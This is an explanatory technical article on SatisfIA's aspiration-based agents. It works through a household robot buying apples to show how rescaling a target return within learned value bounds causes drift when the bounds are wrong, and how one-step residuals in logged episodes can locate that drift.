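# How errors in value bounds add up when an agent passes a target return from step to step

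## Agents that aim for a target return, and how they pass the target on

An aspiration-based agent is a computer program that chooses its actions so that the expected value of some quantity equals a given number, the aspiration. Most agents in AI research instead maximize such a quantity. The designs discussed here come from SatisfIA, a research project that the mathematician Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

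A task normally takes several steps, and after each one the agent needs a new aspiration for the rest of the task. SatisfIA's agents set it using two bounds, what they take to be the lowest and highest results still attainable. If the aspiration was a quarter of the way up between the bounds before a step, it is a quarter of the way up between the new bounds afterward. With exact bounds, the agent hits its target on average. Bounds that a neural network has learned from experience are rarely exact, and an agent that relies on them at every step may miss its target on average.

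### Rewards, returns and values

Planning and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the rewards their actions bring) both describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The world then moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each move brings a reward, which is a number. An episode is one run through the task, from a starting state to a terminal state where nothing further happens.

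SatisfIA's standard example is a household robot that goes shopping for apples. In the morning the robot is at home and can walk to the market, take public transport, or stay in. Walking always gets it there. Public transport gets it there with probability 2/3; otherwise the market closes first and the robot comes home with nothing. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples each, and the episode ends. The reward for a step is the number of apples gained in that step.

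The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so here it is 0, 3 or 6. The horizon T is the number of steps in an episode, here at most two. Many learning algorithms also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, six apples bought in the second step would count as 5.4. The planning papers and the apple example leave discounting out, which amounts to γ = 1. Those papers also write "Delta" for the reward and "Total" for the return, because more of the quantity need not be better. It could be a client's body mass or the mean temperature of the Earth.

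A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Two value functions describe how a policy π performs. V^π(s) is the expected future return from state s under π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected future return if the agent first takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. Take the policy "use public transport, then buy two packs". Its value at the market is 6. At home, public transport has the value 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4, although no single trip ever brings home four apples. This little calculation is an instance of the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values of the states it can lead to:

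Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + V^π(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the action's possible outcomes. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by each action's probability under π.

### Three goals for the same robot

A maximizer walks to the market and buys two packs. A satisficer aims for at least a given amount. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, whose satisficing agent of 1956 searches through the alternatives until it finds one that returns more than its aspiration. If the household asks for at least 2.5 apples, six apples are fine too, so the goal doesn't rule out maximizing. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that a satisficer able to improve itself can easily reach its goal by turning itself into a maximizer. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, an October 2023 post in which Clément Dumas presented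 his internship with Heitzig, quotes this objection and proposes instead that the expected return should equal the aspiration. A robot with the aspiration 2.5 must then bring home 2.5 apples on average, so it would fail if it brought home six every time.

Aiming at an average makes most sense for tasks that recur. Suppose the household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve. If x apples are left before the weekly trip, it can set the aspiration to 21 + (5 − x). A trip that brings too few apples leaves a lower x before the next one, which raises the next aspiration and keeps the stock near the desired level. Meeting the target on average guarantees less for a one-off task, because its single return may be far from the average.

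SatisfIA wants such agents because it is hard to write down what people actually value. A reward function is usually a stand-in for the real goal, and an agent that maximizes it tends to find cases where a high reward doesn't serve that goal. This is the problem behind Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, warn that maximizing policies often reach a high reward in unintended ways, through extreme or nonsensical actions. SatisfIA would therefore tell a climate-managing system to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than give it a formula in temperature and GDP to maximize. Typically only a few policies would reach a maximum but many meet such a goal, so the designer can prefer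 those with few side effects. Dima and colleagues suggest that even choosing randomly among adequate actions may help, because a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. So far the case for these agents rests on design principles, proofs and simulations in small test environments.

### Which targets are within reach

Let V+(s) be the greatest expected future return that any policy attains from state s, and V−(s) the least. The interval from V−(s) to V+(s) is the feasible range of s. The robot's feasible range at home runs from 0 (stay in) to 6 (walk, buy two packs). An agent can make its expected return equal an aspiration e if and only if e lies in the feasible range of the starting state. By definition, no policy has an expected return outside this range. The agent can attain any e within the range by tossing a weighted coin once, at the start, to decide whether to maximize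 or minimize expected return for the whole episode. For an aspiration of 2.5 starting at home, the robot would maximize with probability 5/12, because 5/12 × 6 = 2.5.

This recipe would be disastrous in any task that matters. An agent that had to restore the Earth's mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet the goal in expectation by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Any safety an aspiration-based agent offers must therefore come from how it reaches the correct average, so SatisfIA's decision rule looks for intermediate actions at each step.

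### The decision rule

Before the episode starts, the agent computes bounds for every state and every action. The bounds for an action, Q−(s, a) and Q+(s, a), are the least and the greatest expected future return once the agent has taken a in s. They satisfy Bellman equations of their own:

Q+(s, a) = E[ r + V+(s′) ], with V+(s) the largest Q+(s, a) over all actions a

Q−(s, a) = E[ r + V−(s′) ], with V−(s) the smallest Q−(s, a) over all actions a

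Both bounds are zero at terminal states. The agent can work backwards from there, one step at a time, to the starting state.

Then it acts. In a state s with an aspiration e inside the feasible range, the agent goes through these steps:

1. **Clip.** For each action a, it moves e to the nearest point of the range from Q−(s, a) to Q+(s, a). The result is the action's own aspiration, e_a. If e already lies in the range, e_a = e.
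2. **Choose two candidates.** It picks a low action, whose aspiration e_low is at most e, and a high action, whose aspiration e_high is at least e.
3. **Mix.** It takes the high action with probability p = (e − e_low) / (e_high − e_low) and the low action otherwise. The average of the two aspirations is then e. If both equal e, any p will do.
4. **Act.** It carries out the chosen action a and observes the next state s′.
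5. **Compute the relative position.** It calculates λ = (e_a − Q−(s, a)) / (Q+(s, a) − Q−(s, a)), which is 0 at the lower bound and 1 at the upper. If the two bounds coincide, SatisfIA's convention is λ = 1/2.
6. **Rescale.** It sets the aspiration for the next state to e′ = V−(s′) + λ × (V+(s′) − V−(s′)) and starts again from step 1.

Candidates for step 2 always exist. The action that attains V+(s) has an upper bound at or above e, so clipping cannot push its aspiration below e. Similarly, the action that attains V−(s) has a lower bound at or below e, so clipping cannot push its aspiration above e. The rule does not otherwise restrict the choice, so a designer can use safety criteria to select among the candidates without changing the expected return.

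An agent that follows the rule needs memory, because what it does in a state depends on the aspiration it arrived with. For example, two robots in the same market may buy different amounts because they came by different routes. Dima and colleagues formally treat the aspiration as part of the agent's memory state.

### The apple market, worked through

These bounds come from working backwards from the end of the episode. The last column shows an aspiration of 2.5 at home, clipped to the range of each action there.

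| State or action | Lower bound | Upper bound | Aspiration after clipping 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market: buy one pack | 3 | 3 | |
| Market: buy two packs | 6 | 6 | |
| Market, as a state | 3 | 6 | |
| Home: walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Home: public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Home: stay in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home, as a state | 0 | 6 | |

The range for public transport comes from the market's range of 3 to 6 apples. The robot reaches the market with probability 2/3 and otherwise gets no apples, so its expected number of apples is between 2/3 × 3 = 2 and 2/3 × 6 = 4.

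Suppose the robot picks staying in as its low action and public transport as its high action. Public transport has the aspiration 2.5, exactly what the robot wants, so the mixing probability is p = 1 and the robot takes the bus for certain. Its aspiration of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4:

λ = (2.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1/4

If the robot reaches the market, its new aspiration is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. If it arrives too late, the feasible range has shrunk to the single point 0, so the new aspiration is 0. The average of the two is 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5, as it should be.

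At the market the robot applies the rule again. Neither purchase yields exactly 3.75 apples, so clipping sets the two actions' aspirations to 3 and 6, and the robot buys two packs with probability (3.75 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 1/4. Over many trips it brings home nothing a third of the time, three apples half of the time and six apples a sixth of the time, for a mean of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 apples.

The aspiration rises when the robot reaches the market because successful trips have to make up for failed ones. If the robot kept its aspiration at 2.5 apples, it would buy one pack of three, the least it can buy, each time it got there. It would then average two apples per outing, half an apple short.

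Other candidate actions lead to different behaviour with the same mean. If staying in is the low action and walking is the high one, the robot walks with probability 5/6. It then has an aspiration of 3, the bottom of the market's range, so it buys one pack, and the mean is again 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. If the robot has an aspiration of 3.5 at home, the ranges for walking and public transport both contain it, and the robot may toss a coin to choose between them. If it walks, it arrives with an aspiration of 3.5. If it takes public transport, λ is 3/4 and it arrives with an aspiration of 5.25.

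### Why the relative position

*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* sets out two requirements for any method of passing on an aspiration. Consistency requires the current aspiration to equal the expected reward plus the expected next aspiration (discounted if γ is below 1). Feasibility requires the next aspiration to lie in the next state's feasible range, because otherwise no choice of actions can meet it. Rescaling satisfies feasibility because λ is between 0 and 1 and so always marks a point inside the new range. If the bounds are correct, rescaling also satisfies consistency, because the map from λ to the new aspiration is linear. In the market example, the range for public transport is the average of the ranges it leads to, so the points a quarter of the way along those ranges average to the point a quarter of the way along its own range.

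A simpler design would fix a single λ for the whole episode. In Dumas's first algorithm, the agent mixed its actions at every step so that the expected value lay a fraction λ of the way from the worst to the best available action value. Dumas calls this fraction the local relative aspiration in his internship report, *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (2023). Fixing λ gives no direct control over the return. In one small test case, the agent reached a particular state with probability λ and then collected 20λ on average, so its expected return was 20λ². Setting λ = 1/2 therefore yields 5, although half of the maximum is 10. A fixed λ can also force the agent to randomize at every step when a definite sequence of actions would have hit the target for certain. SatisfIA's rule avoids both problems because it recomputes λ after every choice of action.

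The agent clips its aspiration when it goes from a state to an action and rescales it only when it goes from an action to the next state. Rescaling both times would also give the right mean, but it can make the total vary more. Suppose the robot can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has an aspiration of 1. With clipping, both actions on the first day keep the aspiration at 1, so the robot buys an apple on the second day only if it didn't buy one on the first, and it always ends with exactly one. With rescaling at both stages, buying nothing on the first day gets an aspiration of 0.5 and buying an apple gets 1.5. The robot tosses a coin to choose between them, has an aspiration of 0.5 on the second day in either case, and tosses another coin. It ends with no apples a quarter of the time and with two apples a quarter of the time.

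When e lies outside an action's range, clipping also sets the action's aspiration to one end of that range. If the agent takes that action, it behaves like a pure minimizer or maximizer for the rest of the episode, as the robot did when it walked to the market with an aspiration of 3.

### The reward received plays no part

The formula for the next aspiration uses λ and the bounds of the next state, but not the reward the agent has just collected. This seems odd at first, since a shopper who wants five apples and has just received two would look for three more.

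The expected reward enters the calculation through the bounds. Q−(s, a) and Q+(s, a) include the expected reward of the coming step, but V−(s′) and V+(s′) do not, so moving the target from the action's range to the next state's range removes it. Suppose that whenever the robot takes public transport, a neighbour at the bus stop gives it two apples or none, with equal probability and independently of whether the bus is late. The gift adds one apple on average, so the range for public transport moves from [2, 4] to [3, 5]. An aspiration of 3.5 now has λ = 1/4, and if the robot again reaches the market, it arrives with an aspiration of 3.75, whether the neighbour gave it two apples or none. The expected return is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, so the target holds on average, but any difference between the gift and its average changes that day's return by the same amount.

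The alternative, the hard update, subtracts the reward just received from the aspiration. This accounts for luck, but the resulting aspiration can fall outside the feasible range. A rescaling agent depends heavily on the bounds because it never compares its target with the reward it has collected and has no other information about how much is still to come.

### Later versions and the state of the project

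The lower and upper bounds in the rule can be the expected returns of any two fixed reference policies, not just the extreme values, provided that the initial aspiration lies between them. More moderate reference policies keep the agent further from extreme behaviour, but they narrow the choice of targets. In the apple market, the reference policies could be "public transport, then one pack" and "public transport, then two packs", which would let the robot accept targets from 2 to 4.

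Dima and colleagues use this freedom to extend the method to several quantities at once. For example, a household might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. With d quantities, the agent needs d + 1 reference policies, whose expected returns form the corners of a simplex (a triangle when d = 2). A linear map from the corners of the action's simplex to those of the next state's simplex replaces λ. The aspiration can also be a set of acceptable values. With one quantity, this set is an interval, which the agent shifts into each action's range and shrinks if it does not fit. The agent then draws one candidate freely from all its actions, pairs it with a counteracting action on the other side of the target, and gives the free choice as much probability as the target allows.

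Satisficing is a special case of interval aspirations, in which the acceptable interval runs from e up to the maximum. Because the intervals may shrink from step to step, an agent that starts as a satisficer can later have an aspiration whose upper end is below the maximum then attainable. According to Dima and colleagues, such an agent can in this way become a proper aspiration-based agent, which avoids maximization in more situations than a satisficer would.

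The slightly corrected version of their text, dated 25 February 2025, appears to contain the newest form of the algorithm. The project has published little on it since. Heitzig's last listed forum post on aspiration-based designs is from July 2024, and he now advertises a project on "safety by empowerment" in his profile. SatisfIA's undated page describes a team of about 15 part-time volunteers seeking funding.

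Two recent papers by Heitzig and Potham, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), describe an agent that looks after people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The agent maximizes a measure of this ability "softly", which means that better actions get a higher probability but the best one isn't certain to be chosen. This design still reflects the worry about over-optimization, but it uses an objective function, whereas SatisfIA had set out to formulate goals without one.

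*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), a paper from outside the project, counts a target as feasible in a given situation if the value of some available action matches it or comes arbitrarily close. It measures the error of a choice as the mismatch between the target and the value of the chosen action, so the luck of a single run does not affect it. This definition covers only one decision, whereas an agent that passes its target on makes a series of decisions, each with an aspiration that depends on the bounds it used earlier.

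### Bounds from a model and bounds from experience

SatisfIA's rule takes the bounds as given, and an agent can get them in two ways. One is to plan with a model of the task that gives the probabilities of all next states and the expected rewards. If the task is finite and never returns to an earlier state, one backward pass yields the exact bounds for that model. According to Dima and colleagues, preparing an episode takes an amount of computation proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. If the model is inaccurate, the bounds can still be wrong for the real task. The guarantee that the agent hits its target also assumes correct transition probabilities.

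The project did not begin there. As *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) records, Dumas did the early work as a bachelor's student under Heitzig's supervision, with agents that learn. A learning agent has no table of probabilities and sees only one transition at a time. Q-learning, the standard method for maximizers, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) and after each step moves it a little way towards the number

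y = r + γ × (the largest current estimate Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′)

The same procedure learns a lower bound if it uses the smallest estimate instead of the largest. When a task has too many states for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates, and the method becomes a deep Q-network (DQN).

Errors have several sources. The agent sees only finitely many transitions and rarely visits some states. Because y is partly an estimate, a mistake about a later state spreads to earlier ones. A network also shares its parameters among all states, so correcting its output for one state changes its output for others.

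Dumas's first rescaling agent had a further complication. It trained three functions together, and these functions and the agent's policy depended on each other. One function was the expected return of the policy. The other two were a lower and an upper bound, which assumed the worst or the best action at the next step and the agent's own policy after that. Towards the end of the internship, he and Heitzig found a way to separate them. The agent can learn its two bounds independently from two reference policies, then get its own action values by clipping the aspiration between the bounds. This also lets a user change the aspiration without retraining the agent. After trouble with the learning algorithms, Heitzig moved the project to planning, where they could study the decision rule separately from those algorithms. Dima and colleagues still expect that agents can learn the reference values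 in tasks too complex for exact computation.

A maximizer can choose well even with quite poor estimates, because it only has to rank the best action first. If its network undervalued every action by the same amount, it would still make the same choice. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* points out that a rescaling agent needs the values themselves to be accurate, because it divides by the width of one estimated range and multiplies by the width of another. A planner computes the range for public transport from the market's range, so the two agree. A learning agent's network estimates the two ranges separately, so they may not agree.

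Suppose the robot's network has learned every bound in the apple market correctly except the upper bound for public transport, which it estimates at 3 instead of 4. A maximizer with this network would still walk and buy two packs. The rescaling robot with an aspiration of 2.5 takes public transport as before, but now computes λ = (2.5 − 2) / (3 − 2) = 1/2 and arrives at the market with an aspiration of 4.5. Its expected return is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. The bound error, the difference between the estimated bound and the true one, is one apple. The drift, the difference between the agent's true expected return and its initial aspiration, is half an apple after a single rescaling.

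## Which errors in the bounds shift the final return

The robot in the last example aimed for 2.5 apples but averaged 3 because its network put the upper bound for public transport at 3 instead of 4. Other errors in the bounds, some just as large, leave the average exactly on target. Whether an error shifts the average depends on how well the bound for an action fits the bounds for the states it can lead to. The proof that exact bounds give no drift shows this, because it uses the values of the bounds in only one line.

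### Why exact bounds give no drift

SatisfIA's proof covers finite tasks that never return to an earlier state. It has four premises:

1. The agent's model has the correct transition probabilities and expected rewards.
2. The initial aspiration lies in the feasible range of the starting state.
3. The bounds satisfy their Bellman equations, so each bound for an action equals the expected reward plus the average of the same bound over the next states.
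4. Rescaling is linear, with the same λ for every state that might come next.

The claim is that an agent in any state, with an aspiration e inside the feasible range, will collect exactly e from there on, on average. At a terminal state this is trivial, since both bounds are 0, the aspiration is therefore 0, and there is nothing left to collect. Now suppose the claim holds for all the states that an action a can lead to. If the agent takes a with the aspiration e_a, its expected future return is

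E[ r + e′ ]

= E[ r + (1 − λ) V−(s′) + λ V+(s′) ]

= (1 − λ) E[ r + V−(s′) ] + λ E[ r + V+(s′) ]

= (1 − λ) Q−(s, a) + λ Q+(s, a)

= e_a

The first expression follows from assuming the claim for the next states, and the second from substituting the rescaling rule. The third follows because the agent fixes λ before it knows the next state, so λ is a constant inside the average. The fourth uses the Bellman equations and therefore depends on the premise that the model is correct. The last step uses the definition of λ.

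The agent mixes two actions so that their aspirations average e, which is possible because e lies in the feasible range. The claim therefore holds for the state as well as for the action. Repeating the argument back to the starting state shows that the expected return equals the initial aspiration, so the drift is zero.

Dumas proves the step from action to next state separately in an appendix to his internship report. His proof doesn't require the bounds to be the extremes. Dima and colleagues prove the same step for several quantities at once, using one weight per reference policy instead of 1 − λ and λ.

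### A running sum with a constant average

The proof can also run forwards, by tracking the sum of the reward received so far and the agent's current aspiration. This sum starts as the initial aspiration and ends as the return, because the final aspiration is 0. Each transition adds a reward r and replaces e_a by e′. By the calculation above, r + e′ equals e_a on average, so the sum varies randomly but its expected value never changes (it is a martingale).

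For the robot that takes public transport with an aspiration of 2.5, the sum starts at 2.5. After the trip it is 3.75 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, which averages 2.5. After the purchase it is 0, 3 or 6, and the average is still 2.5.

The forward version has the practical advantage of treating each step separately. A step with correct bounds does not change the average of the sum, even if earlier steps went wrong. The drift is the total of the average changes that each step makes to the sum.

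### What a wrong bound adds

From here on, let V−, V+, Q− and Q+ stand for the numbers the agent actually uses, whether or not they are right. The E in the following formulas is an average over what really happens, whatever the agent's model predicts. With estimated bounds, the Bellman equations hold only up to an error. The derivation therefore needs a name for this error, the one-step residual (also known as the Bellman residual):

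b−(s, a) = E[ r + V−(s′) ] − Q−(s, a)

b+(s, a) = E[ r + V+(s′) ] − Q+(s, a)

Substituting these into the proof changes only the line that used the Bellman equations, and the result becomes

E[ r + e′ ] = e_a + (1 − λ) b− + λ b+

So one step changes the running sum, on average, by (1 − λ) b− + λ b+. Adding up all steps of an episode gives

drift = E[ sum over all steps of (1 − λ) b− + λ b+ ] + clipping term

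The clipping term covers cases in which no mix of actions gives the aspiration the agent needs. It is zero in most of the examples here, and a later example shows where it comes from. If the agent discounts future rewards, V− and V+ in the residuals are multiplied by γ, and a contribution from t steps after the start is multiplied by γ^t.

If an action's upper bound is too high relative to the bounds that follow it, b+ is negative and the return falls short of the target. If the action's bounds are too low, the residuals are positive and the return overshoots the target. When the aspiration is close to one bound, the weights make the agent sensitive mainly to errors in that bound.

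Suppose only the upper bound for public transport is wrong, at 5 apples instead of 4. With an aspiration of 2.5, the robot computes λ = 0.5/3 = 1/6 and arrives at the market with an aspiration of 3.5. Its expected return is 2/3 × 3.5, or about 2.33 apples. The residual b+ is 4 − 5 = −1, and multiplying it by λ gives the drift of −1/6. The table shows the same calculation for other values of this bound.

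| Upper bound for public transport | λ | Aspiration at the market | Expected return | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 4.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 4 (correct) | 1/4 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 3.5 | 2.33 | −0.17 |
| 8 | 1/12 | 3.25 | 2.17 | −0.33 |

A bound that is one apple too low shifts the return three times as far as a bound that is one apple too high, because the error affects both the residual and its weight, λ. Raising the bound makes the residual larger but its weight smaller. However high the bound goes, the robot still collects at least the 2 apples that public transport yields at worst, so it never falls short by more than half an apple. Lowering the bound increases both the residual and its weight, until the robot always buys two packs.

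The drift formula sums errors only along the agent's own path, so errors about actions it never takes contribute nothing directly. A robot with the wrong bound of 5 could also choose staying in and walking as its two candidates, and it would then average exactly 2.5 apples. So when bounds are wrong, the choice of candidate actions affects the mean, and a safety criterion that favours public transport also favours the action with the faulty estimate.

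### A bound far from the extreme can be harmless

Now let the upper bound be the value of a more moderate policy, which buys two packs at the market with probability 2/3 and one pack otherwise. This policy averages 5 apples at the market, so its value for public transport is 2/3 × 5 = 10/3. Measured against the greatest attainable returns, 6 and 4, the bounds are off by 1 and 2/3. The robot computes

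λ = (2.5 − 2) / (10/3 − 2) = 0.375

and its aspiration at the market is 3 + 0.375 × (5 − 3) = 3.75. That is the same aspiration it would have had with the true extremes, and there is no drift.

The bound error is large in this example, but the one-step residual is zero. The value function of any fixed policy satisfies its own Bellman equation, so E[ r + V+(s′) ] equals Q+(s, a) for every action, including actions the policy would never choose. Reference policies therefore cause no drift, however cautious they are, provided the agent knows their values exactly. For an agent that has to learn these values, Dima and colleagues suggest methods such as expected SARSA, which can evaluate a given policy without searching for the best one. Learned values are not exact, and the residuals measure how far they are from satisfying the Bellman equation.

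The moderate policy also shows why the agent may depart from its reference policies at every step. When the robot chooses public transport, it measures its relative position within the range for public transport, so it doesn't matter whether the reference policies would have walked. Mixing actions already compensates for the difference between the state's aspiration and the action's.

### When the bound is out of reach

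Suppose the robot stores the market's upper bound separately from its estimates for the two purchases, and that this stored bound is 8 apples, which no policy attains. Its estimates for the purchases are correct, and its upper bound for public transport, 2/3 × 8 = 16/3, is consistent with the wrong bound for the market, so all residuals are zero.

With an aspiration of 2.5, the error does not change the expected return. The robot computes λ = 0.5 / (10/3) = 0.15 and arrives with an aspiration of 3 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.75, as before. Now suppose the household asks for 5 apples and the robot chooses public transport, whose estimated range now contains 5. Then λ is 0.9 and the aspiration at the market is 7.5. The robot can buy at most two packs there, so clipping lowers the aspiration to 6, a loss of 1.5 apples. Since the robot gets to the market two times out of three, the average loss is one apple,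 and the expected return is 4 instead of 5.

In each state, the clipping term in the drift formula is the average of the chosen actions' aspirations minus the state's aspiration. It is negative if every action's upper bound is below the state's aspiration, and positive if every action's lower bound is above it. The term is zero whenever the agent computes a state's bounds from the bounds of the actions available there, as SatisfIA's rule does, because there are then always suitable candidate actions. It is also zero if a state's bounds are averages over the actions of a reference policy. In these designs, clipping can change the target only at the start, when the user asks for a return outside the first state's estimated range.

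### The same error at every step

In the drift formula, an error in a state's bound changes the residual of the step that leads into that state. If the estimates for the actions there share the error, it also changes the residual of the next step in the opposite direction. If every estimate is wrong by the same amount, these changes almost entirely cancel.

Suppose a robot can buy zero or one apple a day for ten days and should bring home five in total. Its network puts every bound one apple too high, so the feasible range on the first day appears to be 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10. On each of the first nine days, the bounds for an action and the bounds for the next day are both one apple too high, so their difference is correct and the residuals are zero. On the last day there is no next-day estimate to cancel the error. The network estimates that the two actions yield 1 and 2 apples, when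 they really yield 0 and 1. The robot therefore brings home four apples on average, one fewer than it should. Over a hundred days it would also be one apple short.

In general, adding a constant c to both bounds at every step before the end causes a drift of −c, all of it at the last step. λ does not affect this drift, because b− and b+ are both −c at that step. If the task can end early, the drift occurs at whichever step ends it. For example, if all bounds in the apple market are one apple too high and the household asks for 3.5 apples, the robot that takes public transport averages 2.5, and a third of the loss comes from trips that end with the market closed.

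The same cancellation occurs in value function estimation. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) compare the Bellman error of an estimated value function, which is the one-step residual with the opposite sign, with its value error, the distance from the true value. In their first example, one estimate is too high by 1 everywhere and another is off by +1 or −1 at random, so both have a value error of 1. The first estimate has a Bellman error of only 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for the common choice γ = 0.99, while the second has one that averages 1 in absolute value. They conclude that the size of the Bellman error is a poor substitute for value error.

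Adding a discount factor γ to an aspiration-based agent doesn't change the total effect of the constant offset. Each step before the last loses c(1 − γ) and the last step loses c, so the discounted losses still add up to c. A residual of 0.01 at every step doesn't guarantee a small drift, because the drift depends on the signed sum of the residuals along the path. An average of absolute or squared residuals discards the signs.

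### Does rescaling need exact values?

Dumas wrote in his internship report that aspiration rescaling "demands exact Q values". A table in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* also lists "Exact Q" as the condition for success, although the post's text requires only quantitatively good approximations.

The drift formula supports the weaker claim that exact extremes are sufficient but not necessary, as the moderate reference policy shows. Dumas observes one page later in the internship report that his proof also works for other bounds. The proof requires each action's bound to match the reward and the bounds that follow it. Even this only has to hold on average, along the paths the agent takes and with the weights λ and 1 − λ.

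Rescaling is still more demanding than maximizing, which tolerates a constant offset in the estimates. The rescaling agent compares its estimates with an outside number, the target, so a constant offset matters.

The formula also helps locate a problem in Dumas's first rescaling agent. Two of its three networks supplied the bounds for an action, but the bounds for a state were the smallest and largest action values from the third. A residual therefore compared the output of one network with the output of another. If the third network lagged behind the other two during training, every step could have a residual even if each network was nearly correct. In the later design, one network gives the lower bounds for both states and actions and another gives the upper bounds, so each network only has to be consistent with itself.

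### Older forms of the identity

If the aspiration equals the agent's own upper bound for the first state, λ is 1 at every step, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and only b+ remains in the drift formula. The formula is then a standard result. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives it as a lemma: the estimated value of the first state, minus the return the greedy policy achieves, equals the sum of the Bellman residuals along that policy's path. These residuals have the opposite sign to b+, so the lemma agrees with the drift formula. The lemma holds for any sequence of functions that ends in zero, even if they are not the values of any policy.

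*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a version for a fixed policy, calls it the "residual visitation lemma", and remarks that the result is well known but not clearly stated elsewhere. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove, as a theorem, that the value error of an action is the expected discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the policy's later path. They use this to show that the size of the Bellman errors is only loosely linked to the size of the value error. If the average absolute Bellman error is 1 and γ is 0.99, the average value error can be between about 0.5 and 100.

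All these proofs use a telescoping sum. They add up the reward plus the next value minus the current value at each step, so the intermediate values cancel. The performance difference lemma (Kakade and Langford, 2002) also uses one. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it by following one policy but evaluating each state with the exact value function of another. Each step then contributes the advantage of the chosen action, which is its value minus the value of the state. A rescaling agent has no such term because it starts from the value of the action it has chosen, and because its mixing probabilities balance the better actions against the worse ones.

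A corresponding identity holds for planners whose model is wrong. A planner's bounds satisfy the Bellman equations of its model exactly, but the residuals in the drift formula are averages over the real world, so they are nonzero wherever the model has the wrong expected reward or the wrong probabilities. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) derives the general identity for a fixed policy: its true return minus the model's predicted return equals the sum of the model's one-step errors, averaged over the states that really occur.

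Suppose the robot's model puts the probability that public transport arrives in time at 1/2, when it is actually 2/3. The robot then computes a range of 1.5 to 3 for public transport. With an aspiration of 2.5, λ is 2/3, the aspiration at the market is 5, and the actual expected return is 2/3 × 5, or about 3.33 apples. The residuals are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for the lower bound and 4 − 3 = 1 for the upper. Weighted by 1/3 and 2/3, they add up to 5/6, which is the drift from the original aspiration. A planner with a wrong model therefore drifts much as a learner with inconsistent estimates does, but it can't detect the error by checking its bounds against its own model.

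### Testing for drift with logged episodes

Checking a bound for bound error requires knowledge of the true extreme, which a learning agent doesn't have. The residuals only involve rewards, observed next states and the agent's own estimates, so the agent can estimate them from a log. For each step, it records

δ = r + e′ − e_a

that is, the reward plus the next aspiration minus the aspiration of the action it took. The average of δ over many transitions is the average of (1 − λ) b− + λ b+. Summing δ over each episode and averaging over the episodes gives the drift apart from the clipping term, which the agent can read off exactly from its own aspirations and mixing probabilities.

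For the robot whose upper bound for public transport is 5, δ is 3.5 − 2.5 = +1 on a successful trip and 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 on a failed one. The drift is the average, 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −1/6. At the market, δ is always zero. δ varies so much from trip to trip that the robot needs about 390 trips to reduce the standard error to half the size of the drift.

The household could also count the apples and compare the average with the target. That takes about 510 trips for the same precision, because the counts also vary with the robot's random choice between its two purchases. The log therefore saves only a modest number of trips, and it offers little else for measuring the total drift. It is more useful for finding where the drift arises. In this example all of it comes from public transport, and if the robot logs r + V+(s′) − Q+(s, a) and its counterpart for the lower bound separately, it also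 finds that the drift comes only from the upper bound.

The separate residuals can also predict the drift for other targets, because b− and b+ depend on the state and the action but not on the aspiration. With b+ = −1 and b− = 0 from the logs, a robot that takes public transport with an aspiration of 3.5 will have λ = 1/2, so its expected return should be 3, which direct calculation confirms. The prediction assumes that the new target leads to the same actions, or at least to actions that occur in the log.

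The training loss cannot replace this test. A deep Q-network squares the difference between its estimate and a single observed outcome, so the loss includes chance variation in the outcomes. For the upper bound of public transport, the outcome is either a market worth 6 apples or nothing. The average squared difference is 8 with the correct bound of 4 and 9 with the wrong bound of 5. Training therefore favours the correct bound, but someone who only saw a loss of 9 could not tell whether the bound was too high, too low or correct.

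The test must cover the agent's whole path, including the end of the episode. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if a dataset lacks even one transition the policy may make, value estimates can have zero Bellman error on all the data and still be wrong on some of it. In their simplest case, the data contain the step from a first state to a second but nothing about what happens afterwards, so the estimates for the two states can be consistent with each other however wrong they are.

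The same problem can occur in the apple market example. Suppose the robot's range is 3 to 5 apples for public transport and 4.5 to 7.5 at the market, where the two ends of the range are its estimates for the two purchases. If the log stops before the purchases, δ averages zero, because two thirds of 4.5 is 3 and two thirds of 7.5 is 5. But a household that asks for 3.5 apples gets 2.5. The missing apple would show up only in records of the purchases, which each yield 1.5 apples less than the robot estimates.

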